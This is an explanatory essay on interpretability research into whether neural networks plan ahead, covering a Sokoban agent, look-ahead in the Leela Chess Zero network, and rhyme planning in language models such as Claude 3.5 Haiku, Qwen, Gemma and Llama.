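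On the other reading, the network finds routes on a map of the current board without simulating any events. A simpler network can solve mazes this way. In *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, which describes the work that led to the Sokoban project, a researcher at FAR AI trained a network to colour in the path between two points on 9-by-9 mazes, then ran it on a 33-by-33 maze. Judging by its successive outputs, the network marks the two end points as positive and the dead ends as negative, and spreads both values along the corridors. The spread pauses at each junction until all branches but one have filled, and the path is what remains. Like the Sokoban network, the maze network spreads positive and negative values from square to square and works on larger boards, but it does so without representing anyone walking through the maze.

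Models of the brain have used similar mechanisms. *Can the brain use waves to solve planning problems?* (2021) simulates a sheet of neurons in which waves spread out from a goal. A patch of activity representing the current position follows the waves back to their source, even when some squares are blocked. *Rapid, parallel path planning by propagating wavefronts of spiking neural activity* (2012) describes a similar process as "parallel mental search". That label doesn't establish whether such a wave simulates journeys or only marks which way leads to the goal.

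The strongest argument for route-finding is that the signals known to stop a path come from the current board. After each real push, the network sees the new board and can repair its paths, so it could solve many levels without working out future boards. Its success in ordinary play is therefore weak evidence that it predicts them. The network may also have learned separate rules against blocking corridors. Taufeeque and colleagues mention heuristics that prevent stuck boxes, but they have not traced how these work, and they cannot explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. Moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

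The comparison with the maze network is imperfect because that network's values encode only whether a square belongs to the path, while a path channel encodes which way a box on that square will go. The kernels turn each direction into the correct next position, so they represent the effects of actions well enough to simulate the movement of a single box. It is still unknown whether the network simulates the whole game, in which one push changes what the next can do. The lack of evidence that it represents a future board is only weak evidence that it doesn't, since Bush and colleagues looked mainly for properties of single squares.

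An experiment could test whether the network works out future boards or only finds routes on the present one, by changing its plan while the real board stays the same. Suppose box 1 stands in a doorway that box 2 has to pass through. While the agent stands still, the experimenters edit the path channels so that the network plans to push box 1 out of the doorway, either to a square on box 2's route or to one beside it. If the network works out future boards, its path for box 2 should run through the doorway and go around box 1's planned square only when that square is on the route. If it only finds routes on the present board, its path for box 2 should not go through the doorway in either case until the agent moves box 1.

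A fixed rule that steers planned paths away from each other could produce part of this result. The experimenters should therefore also reverse the order, putting box 2's pushes in the short-term channels and box 1's in the long-term ones. Box 1 would then still be in the doorway when box 2 arrived. A network that simulates the sequence should treat the doorway as blocked again and ignore the square where box 1 will end up, while a fixed rule would have the same effect in either order.

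## Look-ahead in a chess network

The Sokoban network learned from rewards alone, so it could not have copied its plans from another planner. The neural network in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero learned by imitating the results of a search program, so if it finds a deep move, the obvious explanation is a cached plan.

### Training on the results of a search

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela for short, follows the design of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its network takes in a position and has two outputs. The policy output gives each legal move a probability, and the value output estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. In normal play, a search program uses both to explore possible continuations. From each position in its tree, the search follows the move with the highest score:

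score = Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through this move, and P is the policy's probability for it. The search has tried this move n times and all moves from the same position N times in total, and c sets the weight of the second term. Suppose c = 2 and N = 100. A quiet move with P = 0.6, Q = 0 and n = 80 scores 0.15. A sacrifice, which gives up a piece for a later gain, has P = 0.1, Q = 0.5 and n = 20 and scores 0.60, so the search tries it next. Good results can therefore outweigh a low initial probability. When the search ends, the engine plays the move it has tried most often.

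Most of the research is on a version with 15 layers and about 109 million weights. It learned from searches guided by an earlier network. If a search had spent 750 of 1,000 visits on one move, training pushed the new network towards giving that move a probability of 0.75. Without search, the network chooses a move in a single pass and still plays well. A Lichess bot that used only the policy output of a slightly smaller version reached ratings above 2600.

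Leela's good play doesn't show whether its layers look ahead or only retrieve what the teacher found, and the same is true of Ruoss and colleagues' chess network. Experimenters can't give Leela thinking time, as they did in Sokoban, because it computes each move in a single pass.

Leela's layout makes its internal workings easier to examine. The network keeps a separate vector of activations for each of the 64 squares, and components called attention heads pass information between squares. A move's score depends only on the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) guessed that the network might also represent later moves on the squares those moves involve.

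### Puzzles that defeat simple heuristics

Strong players choose many moves without looking ahead, and a network could do the same, so Jenner and colleagues needed positions where simple heuristics fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a recorded best line for both sides. Each side's turn counts as one move, so the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then moves a rook to h4 for checkmate.

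The researchers discarded every puzzle that a much weaker network, with 390,000 weights, could solve. They kept only those in which Leela gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at least 50 per cent and the opponent's reply was fairly obvious. This left 22,500 puzzles, with a higher share of sacrifices than the original set. The reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83 per cent of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the original ones, usually because it captured the piece there.

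Activation patching required a near-copy of each puzzle in which the winning move no longer worked. A program generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. It kept candidates that cut Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10 per cent but hardly lowered the weak network's. Of these, it chose the one that altered the weak network's output least. The two versions of a puzzle therefore differ in a detail that strongly affects Leela's output but has little effect on a weak network's.

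### Three tests of the third move

Jenner and colleagues measured effects in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the right first move. They copied activations from the altered position into the original, one square and layer at a time. In the early layers, copying the square with the altered piece had the largest effect, and in the late layers, copying the first move's landing square did. Neither result is surprising, because the two inputs differ only at the altered square and the network reads its answer from the landing square.

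In the middle layers, however, the landing square of the third move became important. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Patching the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by an average of 0.55, which would reduce 50 per cent to about 37 per cent.

The researchers then asked how information about the third move reaches the first. An attention head assigns a weight to every ordered pair of squares, 4,096 in all, that sets how much information passes from one to the other. One head in layer 12 mattered far more than any other. In 29.8 per cent of puzzles, its largest weight was the one that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting this one weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.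 Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

Another 78 of the network's 360 heads follow the moves of a particular piece, so that a "knight head" links squares a knight's move apart. In puzzles whose best line continues beyond the third move, the researchers took the heads for the piece that would make that move and blocked what they carried away from its landing square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces or blocking a random square had little effect. The network seems to use the piece's future position to work out what the piece could do from there, which is some evidence of chaining.

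The last test used a probe. It compares the activations h₁ at the first move's landing square with the activations h at every other square and picks the square with the highest value of

hᵀ M h₁

where M is a matrix that the probe learns. After layer 12, it found the landing square of the third move in 92 per cent of puzzles. The same kind of probe managed only 15 per cent on a copy of Leela with random weights, so the probe was not solving the puzzles itself. The high score is possible only because Leela solves all these puzzles and each has a single best line, so it says little about ordinary positions.

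The patching results show no sign of the opponent's reply, although the third move usually works only because of that reply. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious to need much computation, or that removing the opponent's best reply from the representation doesn't make the player's first move look worse. The second explanation seems right, since the test measures only the first move's probability. Most of the effects were weaker when the reply landed on a different square from the first move. In those puzzles, the single weight in layer 12 mattered less than the head's other weights combined.

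### Five and seven moves ahead

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, repeated the tests with longer lines and sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The third move's square mattered most when the opponent captured the piece the player had just moved and the player then moved elsewhere. It mattered less when all three moves landed on different squares, and least when the player captured the piece the opponent had just moved.

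The order was the same for the third, fourth and fifth moves. In some types of puzzle, the head in layer 12 also carried information from the fifth move's square to the first move's. The network therefore seems to apply the same mechanism at different depths, as a program that simulates moves would. The mechanism is selective, though, since this head mattered more in lines that end in checkmate and another head in the same layer mattered more in other lines.

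The evidence for the seventh move is weak. Patching its square had a small effect, and the probe did only slightly better on Leela than on a random network. Cruz places the limit of Leela's look-ahead at about this move. Probes could also find the opponent's replies, but patching them had no clear effect. Leela therefore represents the replies, but it is unclear whether it uses them to work out the player's next move.

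### Why a second line matters

The results so far concern only the line that Leela goes on to play. That line could be a cached plan, with "knight to g6, rook to h4" stored as a unit, like the stored route "2, 3, 4" in the ring maze. An agent that simulates possible actions must also represent what would follow from the actions it rejects. If Leela represents different continuations for different first moves in the same position, that is some evidence of action dependence. Evidence that it represents a second line would therefore support a claim of counterfactual simulation more strongly than evidence that it looks further ahead.

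Cruz searched 4 million Lichess puzzles for ones in which Leela gave two first moves a probability of at least 30 per cent each and clearly preferred a single reply and a single third move in both lines. The first and third moves of the two lines also had to land on four different squares. Only about 600 puzzles qualified. Patching the square of one line's third move often made the other line's first move more likely.

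This is partly arithmetic, since the probabilities of all moves add up to one and anything that weakens B tends to help A. But the damage was on a square that B's piece would reach only on the third move, which suggests that each line's continuation supports its own first move. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with a single line, and each group had only 36 to 111 puzzles. The puzzles also provide no evidence about positions in which one move clearly stands out.

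A newer Leela network offers evidence from more ordinary positions. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) split its activations into features, only a few of which are active at once. For each of the network's two most probable moves in a position, they listed the 100 features whose removal changed that move's probability most. On average, only 7 per cent of the features on either list were on both. When the network strongly preferred one move, removing a feature changed later features on the same list by an average of 67 per cent, but those on the other list by only 2 per cent.

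The network thus computes its support for different moves largely in parallel. Its design encourages this, since it calculates each move's score from that move's own squares. Separate scoring is compatible with simulation, because a planner also evaluates each outcome separately before picking the best, but unrelated heuristics for different moves would produce the same separation. Cruz's patches on the third move are more specific evidence that the scores depend on later moves.

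### Solutions that the output overrides

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025; revised autumn 2026) examines puzzles that Leela gets wrong. It uses the "logit lens", which sends the activations from a middle layer straight to the output to show which move the network would choose if the remaining layers added nothing. In a tournament between these early readouts, playing strength rose slowly to a rating of 1117 with three layers left. It then reached 1670 with one layer left and 2268 for the complete network.

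Using nearly the same filters as before, Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 puzzles in which the right move ranked first in a middle layer but not at the output. They also required the network to give the player's later moves a probability above 50 per cent once the earlier moves had been played. Sacrifices featured in 87 per cent of these puzzles, and in 68 per cent the network chose a quiet move instead. Almost half of the best lines ended in checkmate.

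All three signs of look-ahead were present in these puzzles:

- Patching the third move's square lowered the log odds of the right first move by more than 95 per cent of patches to random squares did. This held in 85.9 per cent of the puzzles tested.
- Setting the single weight in layer 12 to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of puzzles, as in the solved ones.
- The probe found the third move in up to 79 per cent of puzzles, compared with 90 per cent of solved ones.

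Sandmann and colleagues tested whether look-ahead produced the right move in the middle layers, which these signs do not establish. They took 2,068 puzzles that showed the patching effect and in which the network ranked the right move first one layer before the end. Cutting the single weight displaced that move from first place in 29.9 per cent of the puzzles, and cutting a similar connection in layer 13 as well raised this to 44.4 per cent. When they instead cut the strongest other weight in each of the two heads, the figure was 7.5 per cent. Look-ahead was therefore necessary in a large minority of these cases. The true share may be higher, since the information can also travel by other routes.

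The word "override" also makes the reversal sound more dramatic than it usually is. The median probability of the right move fell from 26 per cent one layer before the end to 16 per cent at the output. In many puzzles, the last layer decides between moves that had similar probabilities.

### A preference for safe play

To find out what sways the network's choice, Sandmann and colleagues used measures from an old version of Stockfish, such as king safety and threats, to calculate which kinds of moves each layer favours. The last layers shifted towards safe moves. The researchers then steered the activations the other way. The best setting, applied just before the last layer, made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. On 10,000 general puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. On the separate set of overridden puzzles,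 it recovered 71.7 per cent.

Steering towards aggression might work only because puzzle solutions are aggressive. In 98.3 per cent of the overridden puzzles, the right first move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice. With steering, the network also solved about a third of the general puzzles for which no layer had shown the solution, so steering does more than reveal answers the network had already found. Still, the threat-related measures worked better than their association with aggressive moves would predict. When the researchers steered the network in an early layer instead, about three quarters of the gain for the recovered puzzles arose in the last layer. This fits the claim that steering mainly weakens the final override.

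Leela could also have picked up a preference for safety from the search it imitated, if that search made the same mistake. But when Sandmann and colleagues ran the search on the overridden puzzles, it gave an average of 93.1 per cent of its visits to the right move. These positions probably never came up in training, so the network had no stored answers for them and had to generalise, and a preference that suits most positions overrode the solution.

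The table shows how often the complete engine finds the right first move in these puzzles as its search grows. In one version the policy comes from the last layer, and in the other from the layer before it:

| Positions searched | Policy from the last layer | Policy from the layer before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |

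The last layer is still useful overall. With one position searched, the earlier policy gets 23.3 per cent of the ordinary solved puzzles wrong.

### What a wrong move can show

In most of the thousands of puzzles where Leela misses a forced checkmate, internal evidence indicates that it does look ahead. Someone who saw only its moves would probably conclude that it doesn't. The error arises after Leela has represented the correct line, so a better model of chess would not necessarily correct the move.

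An experimenter also can't infer from decoding the third move that Leela will play towards it, because that prediction is wrong in every overridden puzzle. Patching shows that look-ahead causally raises the probability of the right move, even in puzzles that Leela fails, but not that it decides which move ranks first. To test that, an experimenter has to disable the look-ahead and count how often the chosen move changes. Sandmann and colleagues did so for the readout before the last layer, but not for the final choice in solved puzzles.

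Their results on the value output raise a further doubt about how the network evaluates outcomes. In 97 per cent of the overridden puzzles, the network rated the position after the right move above the position after the move it chose, so a program that tried both moves and compared the values would have preferred the right one. Before either move, the value output gave only a 21.6 per cent chance of winning, compared with 75.6 per cent after the right one. The value output estimates how play will actually go, and a weighted average over the moves the network might choose gives almost the same number, 23 per cent, so the low figure doesn't show that the network missed the win.

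### Recognised or computed?

All these measurements could also be explained by Leela recognising a pattern without simulating any moves. Knight sacrifices that prepare a checkmate by a rook occur in many games, and human players learn them as patterns. A network could have a detector for this pattern, with parts on g6 and h4. Damaging the activations at h4 would then make the knight move less likely, a head would have to carry the signal from h4 to g6, and a probe could read h4 as the next landing square. Cruz concedes that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

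Several findings support the sceptic's view. The effects are strongest for sacrifices, and some heads specialise in checkmates, whereas a general simulator should treat all lines alike. The filter excluded only what a very small network can recognise, and a network with nearly 300 times as many weights can store far subtler patterns. Chess networks do learn such patterns. *Chessformer* (2026) describes features in a related network, Maia-3, that respond to forks and pins and activate most strongly on the squares involved.

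The best reply is that the network would need an extremely large number of patterns for whole lines, one for each arrangement of pieces and each length of line. Yet it uses the same heads for the third and fifth moves, and the piece heads follow general rules of movement. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, found that another chess network kept choosing legal moves in positions very unlike its training data and played good moves in unfamiliar puzzles. But it was weaker than programs with an explicit search at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. Both networks seem to combine reusable parts. These parts could be small patterns, and they are steps of a simulation only if the network uses one predicted move to work out the next.

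Manipulability would test whether the network computes the line or recognises a fixed pattern, but none of these studies changed a represented reply to see whether the represented third move changed with it. Suppose the opponent can capture a sacrificed knight with either of two pawns, and each capture allows a different checkmate. An experimenter could edit the activations that represent one capture so that they represent the other. If the network computes the line, the decoded third move should switch to the other checkmate. If it has recognised a fixed pattern, the edit should only weaken the pattern.

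Lin and colleagues came closest, in a position where the queen can give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7. One feature marks squares that the opponent's rook defends, and it was inactive on h7. When the researchers activated it there, several later features for the queen's attack fell to zero, and the probability of the capture dropped from 29 to 9 per cent. The network had changed its assessment of a move in response to altered information about how the opponent could reply. But that information concerned the current board, so the edit tested the consequences of a single move, not a sequence of moves.

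## Language models that choose a rhyme before writing the line

The chess network chooses one move at a time, whereas a language model produces a long series of actions. It writes one token at a time (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark), and each token becomes part of its input for the next. Training mostly rewards predicting the next token, so the model could improvise, choosing each word only for how well it follows the previous ones.

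A rhyming couplet is a good test of whether a model plans ahead, because the first line determines what sound the second must end on. The second line must also make sense, so a model that improvises may write most of it and be left with no rhyming word that fits, while a model that plans can choose the last word first and write towards it. The experimenter knows roughly where that word will appear, and can change it and see whether the words before it change too. Ordinary text rarely has a later word whose sound and position are so predictable. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes on general text to predict a model's later tokens. Eight tokens ahead, the probes did about as well as a guess based on word frequencies.

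### A rabbit at the line break

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected the model to improvise, choosing "rabbit" only when it reached the end of the line because the word fit both the rhyme and the meaning.

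To trace the choice, they trained a more readable network to stand in for parts of Haiku. This network splits Haiku's activations into features, much as Lin and colleagues did for Leela, and they calculated how much each feature contributed to later ones. They found that at the line break, which Haiku processes as a token before starting the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit".

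These calculations describe a stand-in for Haiku, so the researchers tested them by altering Haiku's own activations. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote that his hunger was "a powerful habit". The edit changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. In the original line, the "rabbit" features had promoted features for comparisons, which raised the probability of the word "like". The same kind of edit had no effect at any other token they tried.

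The researchers also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended the line with the inserted word in 70 per cent of cases. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Other results were less natural, such as "who tried to be helpful and green" in a poem about a bot named Claude. The inserted words often didn't rhyme with the first line, so the edit could override the rhyme scheme.

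This is strong evidence that Haiku can choose a last word in advance, but not that it usually does. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. For the other poems, they can't tell whether the model had no plan or had one that their features failed to capture.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) repeated the experiment on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a different method. The researchers trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. At the line break, the description suggested a plan to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the description, converted both versions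 back into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. One resulting line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

The steering worked about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" about equally common. Some lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". The descriptions can contain invented details, so the steering is better evidence of a plan than the descriptions are. The steering shows that the line break influences the rhyme in a second Claude model, though the edit didn't always produce a coherent new plan.

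### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned the Haiku result into a definition. Suppose a model has read n tokens. It engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of a token or concept t that meets two conditions:

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to write t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1.
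- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write a context that makes t fit.

The paper illustrates the difference between forward and backward planning with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model might represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and erasing this representation might stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. That would be forward planning. But there would probably be no backward planning, because the model can write "is" without knowing which city comes next.

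Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test requires a model to prepare for a word by choosing the right article. The prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" should lead to "an accountant", so the model has to write "an" before the noun. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models of different sizes on 458 descriptions of professions and objects, about three quarters of which called for "a".

All the models usually wrote "a" when it was correct. When "an" was correct, the two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters (trained weights), always wrote "a". Performance improved steadily in the middle sizes, but only models with at least 14 billion parameters passed consistently. The 14-billion model wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it.

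In a related task, the prompt says that there were five dogs and four of them went away, and the model has to write "is" before "1". Small models gave the right number but the wrong verb, producing sentences like "there are 1 dog". This suggests that they fail because they don't use the answer to choose the earlier word, even though they can calculate it when they reach it.

In the models that succeeded, features for "accountant" activated features for saying "an" before the model wrote the article. Setting the "accountant" features to zero made "an" less likely. When a model had failed, multiplying such features by five made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Multiplying random features didn't help. The intervention hardly affected cases that required "a", probably because the models write "a" by default.

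When Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features, boosting the "accountant" features did much less, so most of their effect passes through an intermediate step. This counts against the simpler explanation that these features favour "an" directly because the two words often occur together. The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit, but that is less plausible for "is 1", where Hanna and Ameisen found the same pattern. The ability is still inconsistent, since the models did worse at choosing between "el" and "la" in Spanish, and few planning features were active there.

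### Little preparation in couplets

Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines of couplets, and the 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60 per cent of them with an exact rhyme. It usually began the second line with little sign of planning. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending caused it to retrieve the rhyme sound from the end of the first line. When the researchers amplified these features early in the line, most of the models rhymed more than two words sooner than usual.

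To test whether the models plan ahead, the researchers suppressed the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line and added the features for another couplet's rhyme. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40 per cent of cases, which is fairly high given that they often fail to rhyme even without interference.

The test for backward planning compared two versions of the second line, one written normally and one written under steering, both with the last word removed. If steering had made the model prepare for the new rhyme, the steered version should have been easier to finish with that rhyme. But when the researchers steered the model towards the new rhyme again, it produced a word with that rhyme about equally often after either version. The steering had changed some of the earlier words without making the line easier to finish with the new rhyme.

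The larger models showed some preparation over short distances. For example, a feature for saying "night" sometimes became active before the model wrote "in the night". Adding such features to ordinary stories could produce the whole phrase, but the features appeared in a small minority of couplets.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training puts little pressure on a model to plan. If the model fails to predict "an", the training text supplies it anyway, and the model continues from there. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own outputs has to continue from its mistakes, which may put more pressure on it to plan.

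### Steering 23 open models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and reported implicit planning in all of them. They call it forward planning when a model represents properties of a later word, such as its rhyme sound, and backward planning when the model uses that representation to write the words before it.

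The researchers used ten families of rhyming words. To steer a model from rhymes with "sick" to rhymes with "pain", they subtracted its average activations for "sick" lines from those for "pain" lines, multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added the result at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break. Steering at the last word worked in every model, and in most of them it produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, two of Google's open models.

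Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. Without it, Gemma2 9B followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To test whether such lines prepare for their rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply a new last word. The new word belonged to the intended rhyme family more often than chance, even though the line it had to rhyme with was no longer in the input.

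A model can pass this test without choosing the rhyme in advance. A model that improvises picks a last word that rhymes and also fits the words it has just written, so those words will make that ending more likely than chance even if the model wrote them before choosing a rhyme. The changes in intermediate words under steering are better evidence of planning, because they show that the rhyme affects the line before its end.

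Maar and colleagues also found that two attention heads accounted for most of this influence in Gemma2 9B. In four examples, giving these heads the activations they had under steering recovered 59 to 93 per cent of the effect on the next words. The heads mattered mainly towards the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen similarly describe Qwen-3 as using the rhyme mostly in the last few words.

### Decodable in many models, used in one

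Ma and Rui studied where a model holds the rhyme. They distinguish a "planning-compatible representation", which a probe can decode much better at one position than at others, from a "causally active planning site", where replacing the activations changes the rhyme. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters.

Probes trained on 1,000 couplets could often predict the second line's last word from the model's activations at the line break, about eight tokens before the model wrote that word. They did much worse with activations from the first words of the second line. This gap tended to grow with model size and was clear in the largest model of each family.

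For the causal test, the researchers copied activations from a prompt with a different rhyme and counted how often the model switched to that rhyme. The table shows the results of copying the activations from every layer at once:

| Model | Switched after a change at the last word | Switched after a change at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
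| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B made much use of the line break. Around layer 30, influence over the rhyme shifted from the last word to the line break. Changing a single layer at the line break had the largest effect at layer 33, where it switched the rhyme at a rate of 0.63.

Ma and Rui traced this transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. They changed the first line's last word, recorded the five heads' output at the line break, and inserted only that output into an otherwise normal run. The new rhyme appeared 57 per cent of the time, about 90 per cent of the peak effect. Using random sets of heads instead had no effect.

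The small number of prompts is a weakness. Each rate comes from five pairs of first lines with 20 completions each, and the 95 per cent interval for the peak runs from 0.48 to 0.78. A larger experiment with steering vectors found the same difference between the three largest models. The prompts also included the first few words of the second line, such as "when suddenly they", and the researchers scored only the final rhyme. Their main result therefore concerns forward planning and provides little evidence about whether the model prepares for the rhyme.

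### How much of the disagreement is about definitions?

Nainani, Watts and colleagues used the strictest test in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025). They looked for features that favoured a particular future word. A feature passed only if suppressing it changed the next token, changed at least one token between that token and the planned word, and removed the planned word from the text. They gave Gemma-2-2B the carrot line, and it answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No features passed. Some features tracked the sound of "had to grab" and others its idea of compulsion, and the features that favoured "habit" had an effect only when the model was about to write it.

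The same model did pass the test on some programming problems. While writing a command to sort pairs by their second element, it already had a feature for the "1" that would later specify that element. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket early and the program failed. Whether planning occurs therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

The four studies of open models count different things as planning:

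| Study | What must happen | Result in couplets |
|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | Suppressing a future word's feature changes the next token, a later one and the ending | No planning in the one model tested |
| Hanna and Ameisen | A represented target causes the ending and makes earlier words suit it | Forward planning in larger models, little backward |
| Maar and colleagues | Changing a representation changes the rhyme and the words before it | Both kinds in all 23 models |
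| Ma and Rui | Replacing activations at a given position changes the rhyme | Line break used only in Gemma-3-27B |

The studies mostly agree where they measured the same thing. Maar and colleagues found that the line break matters in Gemma-3-27B but not in the Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, and so did Ma and Rui. Ma and Rui didn't test Maar and colleagues' other exception, Gemma2 9B. Hanna and Ameisen tested only Qwen-3, so their results don't conflict with findings about Gemma.

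The position of the edit explains a larger part of the disagreement. The last word of the first line is part of the input. If an experimenter changes "fright" to "fear" there, even a model that doesn't plan ahead will attend to that word at the end of the second line and rhyme with "fear". The edit may have changed the model's representation of the first line without changing any plan for the second. Last-word steering is therefore weak evidence of forward planning, although it worked in all 23 models.

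An edit at the line break is stronger evidence because no rhyming word is written there, but the line break may hold only a copy of the first line's sound. The Haiku result is stronger still, because "rabbit" and "habit" appear nowhere in the prompt. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer towards a specific word, "light" or "night", they changed its probability by at most 20 per cent in Gemma2 9B and 50 per cent in Gemma3 27B. These models may settle on a sound early and choose the word later.

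The line break may also be only one of several positions that hold the rhyme. When Maar and colleagues stopped Gemma3 27B from attending to either the last word or the line break alone, it still rhymed well, but it failed when they blocked both. So an edit can show that a position is able to influence the rhyme even if the model could rhyme without it.

The studies also set different thresholds when testing the choice between "a" and "an". Hanna and Ameisen required consistently correct answers, while Maar and colleagues looked for any shift in the right direction. In all 23 models, steering from "eye" towards "heart" made "an" less common and "a" more common. But the steering vector contains every average difference between the two sets of questions, which may include the upcoming article itself, so the noun may not have caused the change.

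Maar and colleagues checked for this problem in a similar task with Gemma3 27B. In one example, steering from the answer "3" towards "1" made the model write "is" 93 per cent of the time and "1" 58 per cent of the time. When they instead added "is" to the prompt, the model never answered "1", so steering must have changed the answer as well as the verb. But across all the prompts, steering produced "1" only 9 per cent of the time.

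### Useful later, but not stored as a plan

Even a representation that helps the model later may not have arisen as a plan. In *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024), Wu, Morris and Levine distinguish two ways a model could come to hold such information. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one token because it will help with later ones. In their "breadcrumbs" hypothesis, the model computes only what it needs for the next token, and the same information happens to be useful later.

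They tested this by training models so that errors on later tokens could not influence what the model computed at earlier ones. This "myopic" training removes any incentive for pre-caching. It made little difference in models the size of GPT-2, which supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis, but pre-caching became more important in larger models.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a third possibility, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer applies the same weights at every token, so if it learns to compute a feature at tokens where that feature is needed, it may also compute it at tokens where it isn't.

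The researchers showed this with sequences whose first half was random and whose second half repeated the most frequent tokens from the first. Tracking the most frequent token was useless for predicting the first half, but the networks did it anyway, and the researchers' probes detected it. This tracking was weakest when the researchers removed both pre-caching and circuit sharing. In another task, networks had to find the tokens that most often followed "A", and those trained without pre-caching never learned to.

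In couplets, circuit sharing could explain why probes find a rhyme at the line break of models that don't use it there. A model needs to recognise rhyme sounds when it finishes a line, and the same weights may also compute them elsewhere. Alternatively, as Ma and Rui suggest, the line break may gather information from the rhyming word that no later computation uses.

Hanna and Ameisen give another example of this gap between decoding and use. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced an animal. In some models, a probe at the end of the prompt could predict the animal fairly well. But when they replaced all the activations at the last token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the model switched to that animal less than 10 per cent of the time. This doesn't rule out a plan spread over several tokens, and the model could have worked out its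 original choice again from the rest of the story, which was still visible. However, the sentences also gave little sign of preparation, since the words before the animal in "a small, curious fox" would fit a rabbit equally well.

The objection is weaker for Haiku, where changing the "rabbit" features altered the rest of the line as well as its ending. Even if these features arose in training as a by-product, the model can still use them to plan the words that follow.

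### A target is not yet a consequence

Haiku meets the decoupling condition because it represents "rabbit" when that word is neither in the prompt nor the next word it will write. The evidence from Gemma-3-27B is less certain, because its representation of a rhyme sound at the line break may only reflect the preceding text.

None of the studies demonstrates action dependence. A language model's action is writing a token, and the immediate result is a longer text, so the consequence that matters is how that text can continue. A model that simulated its options would represent one likely ending if it wrote "like" next and another if it wrote "a". The experiments show influence in the opposite direction, from a represented ending to the next word. A model could use that ending to choose each word without representing where the other words would lead.

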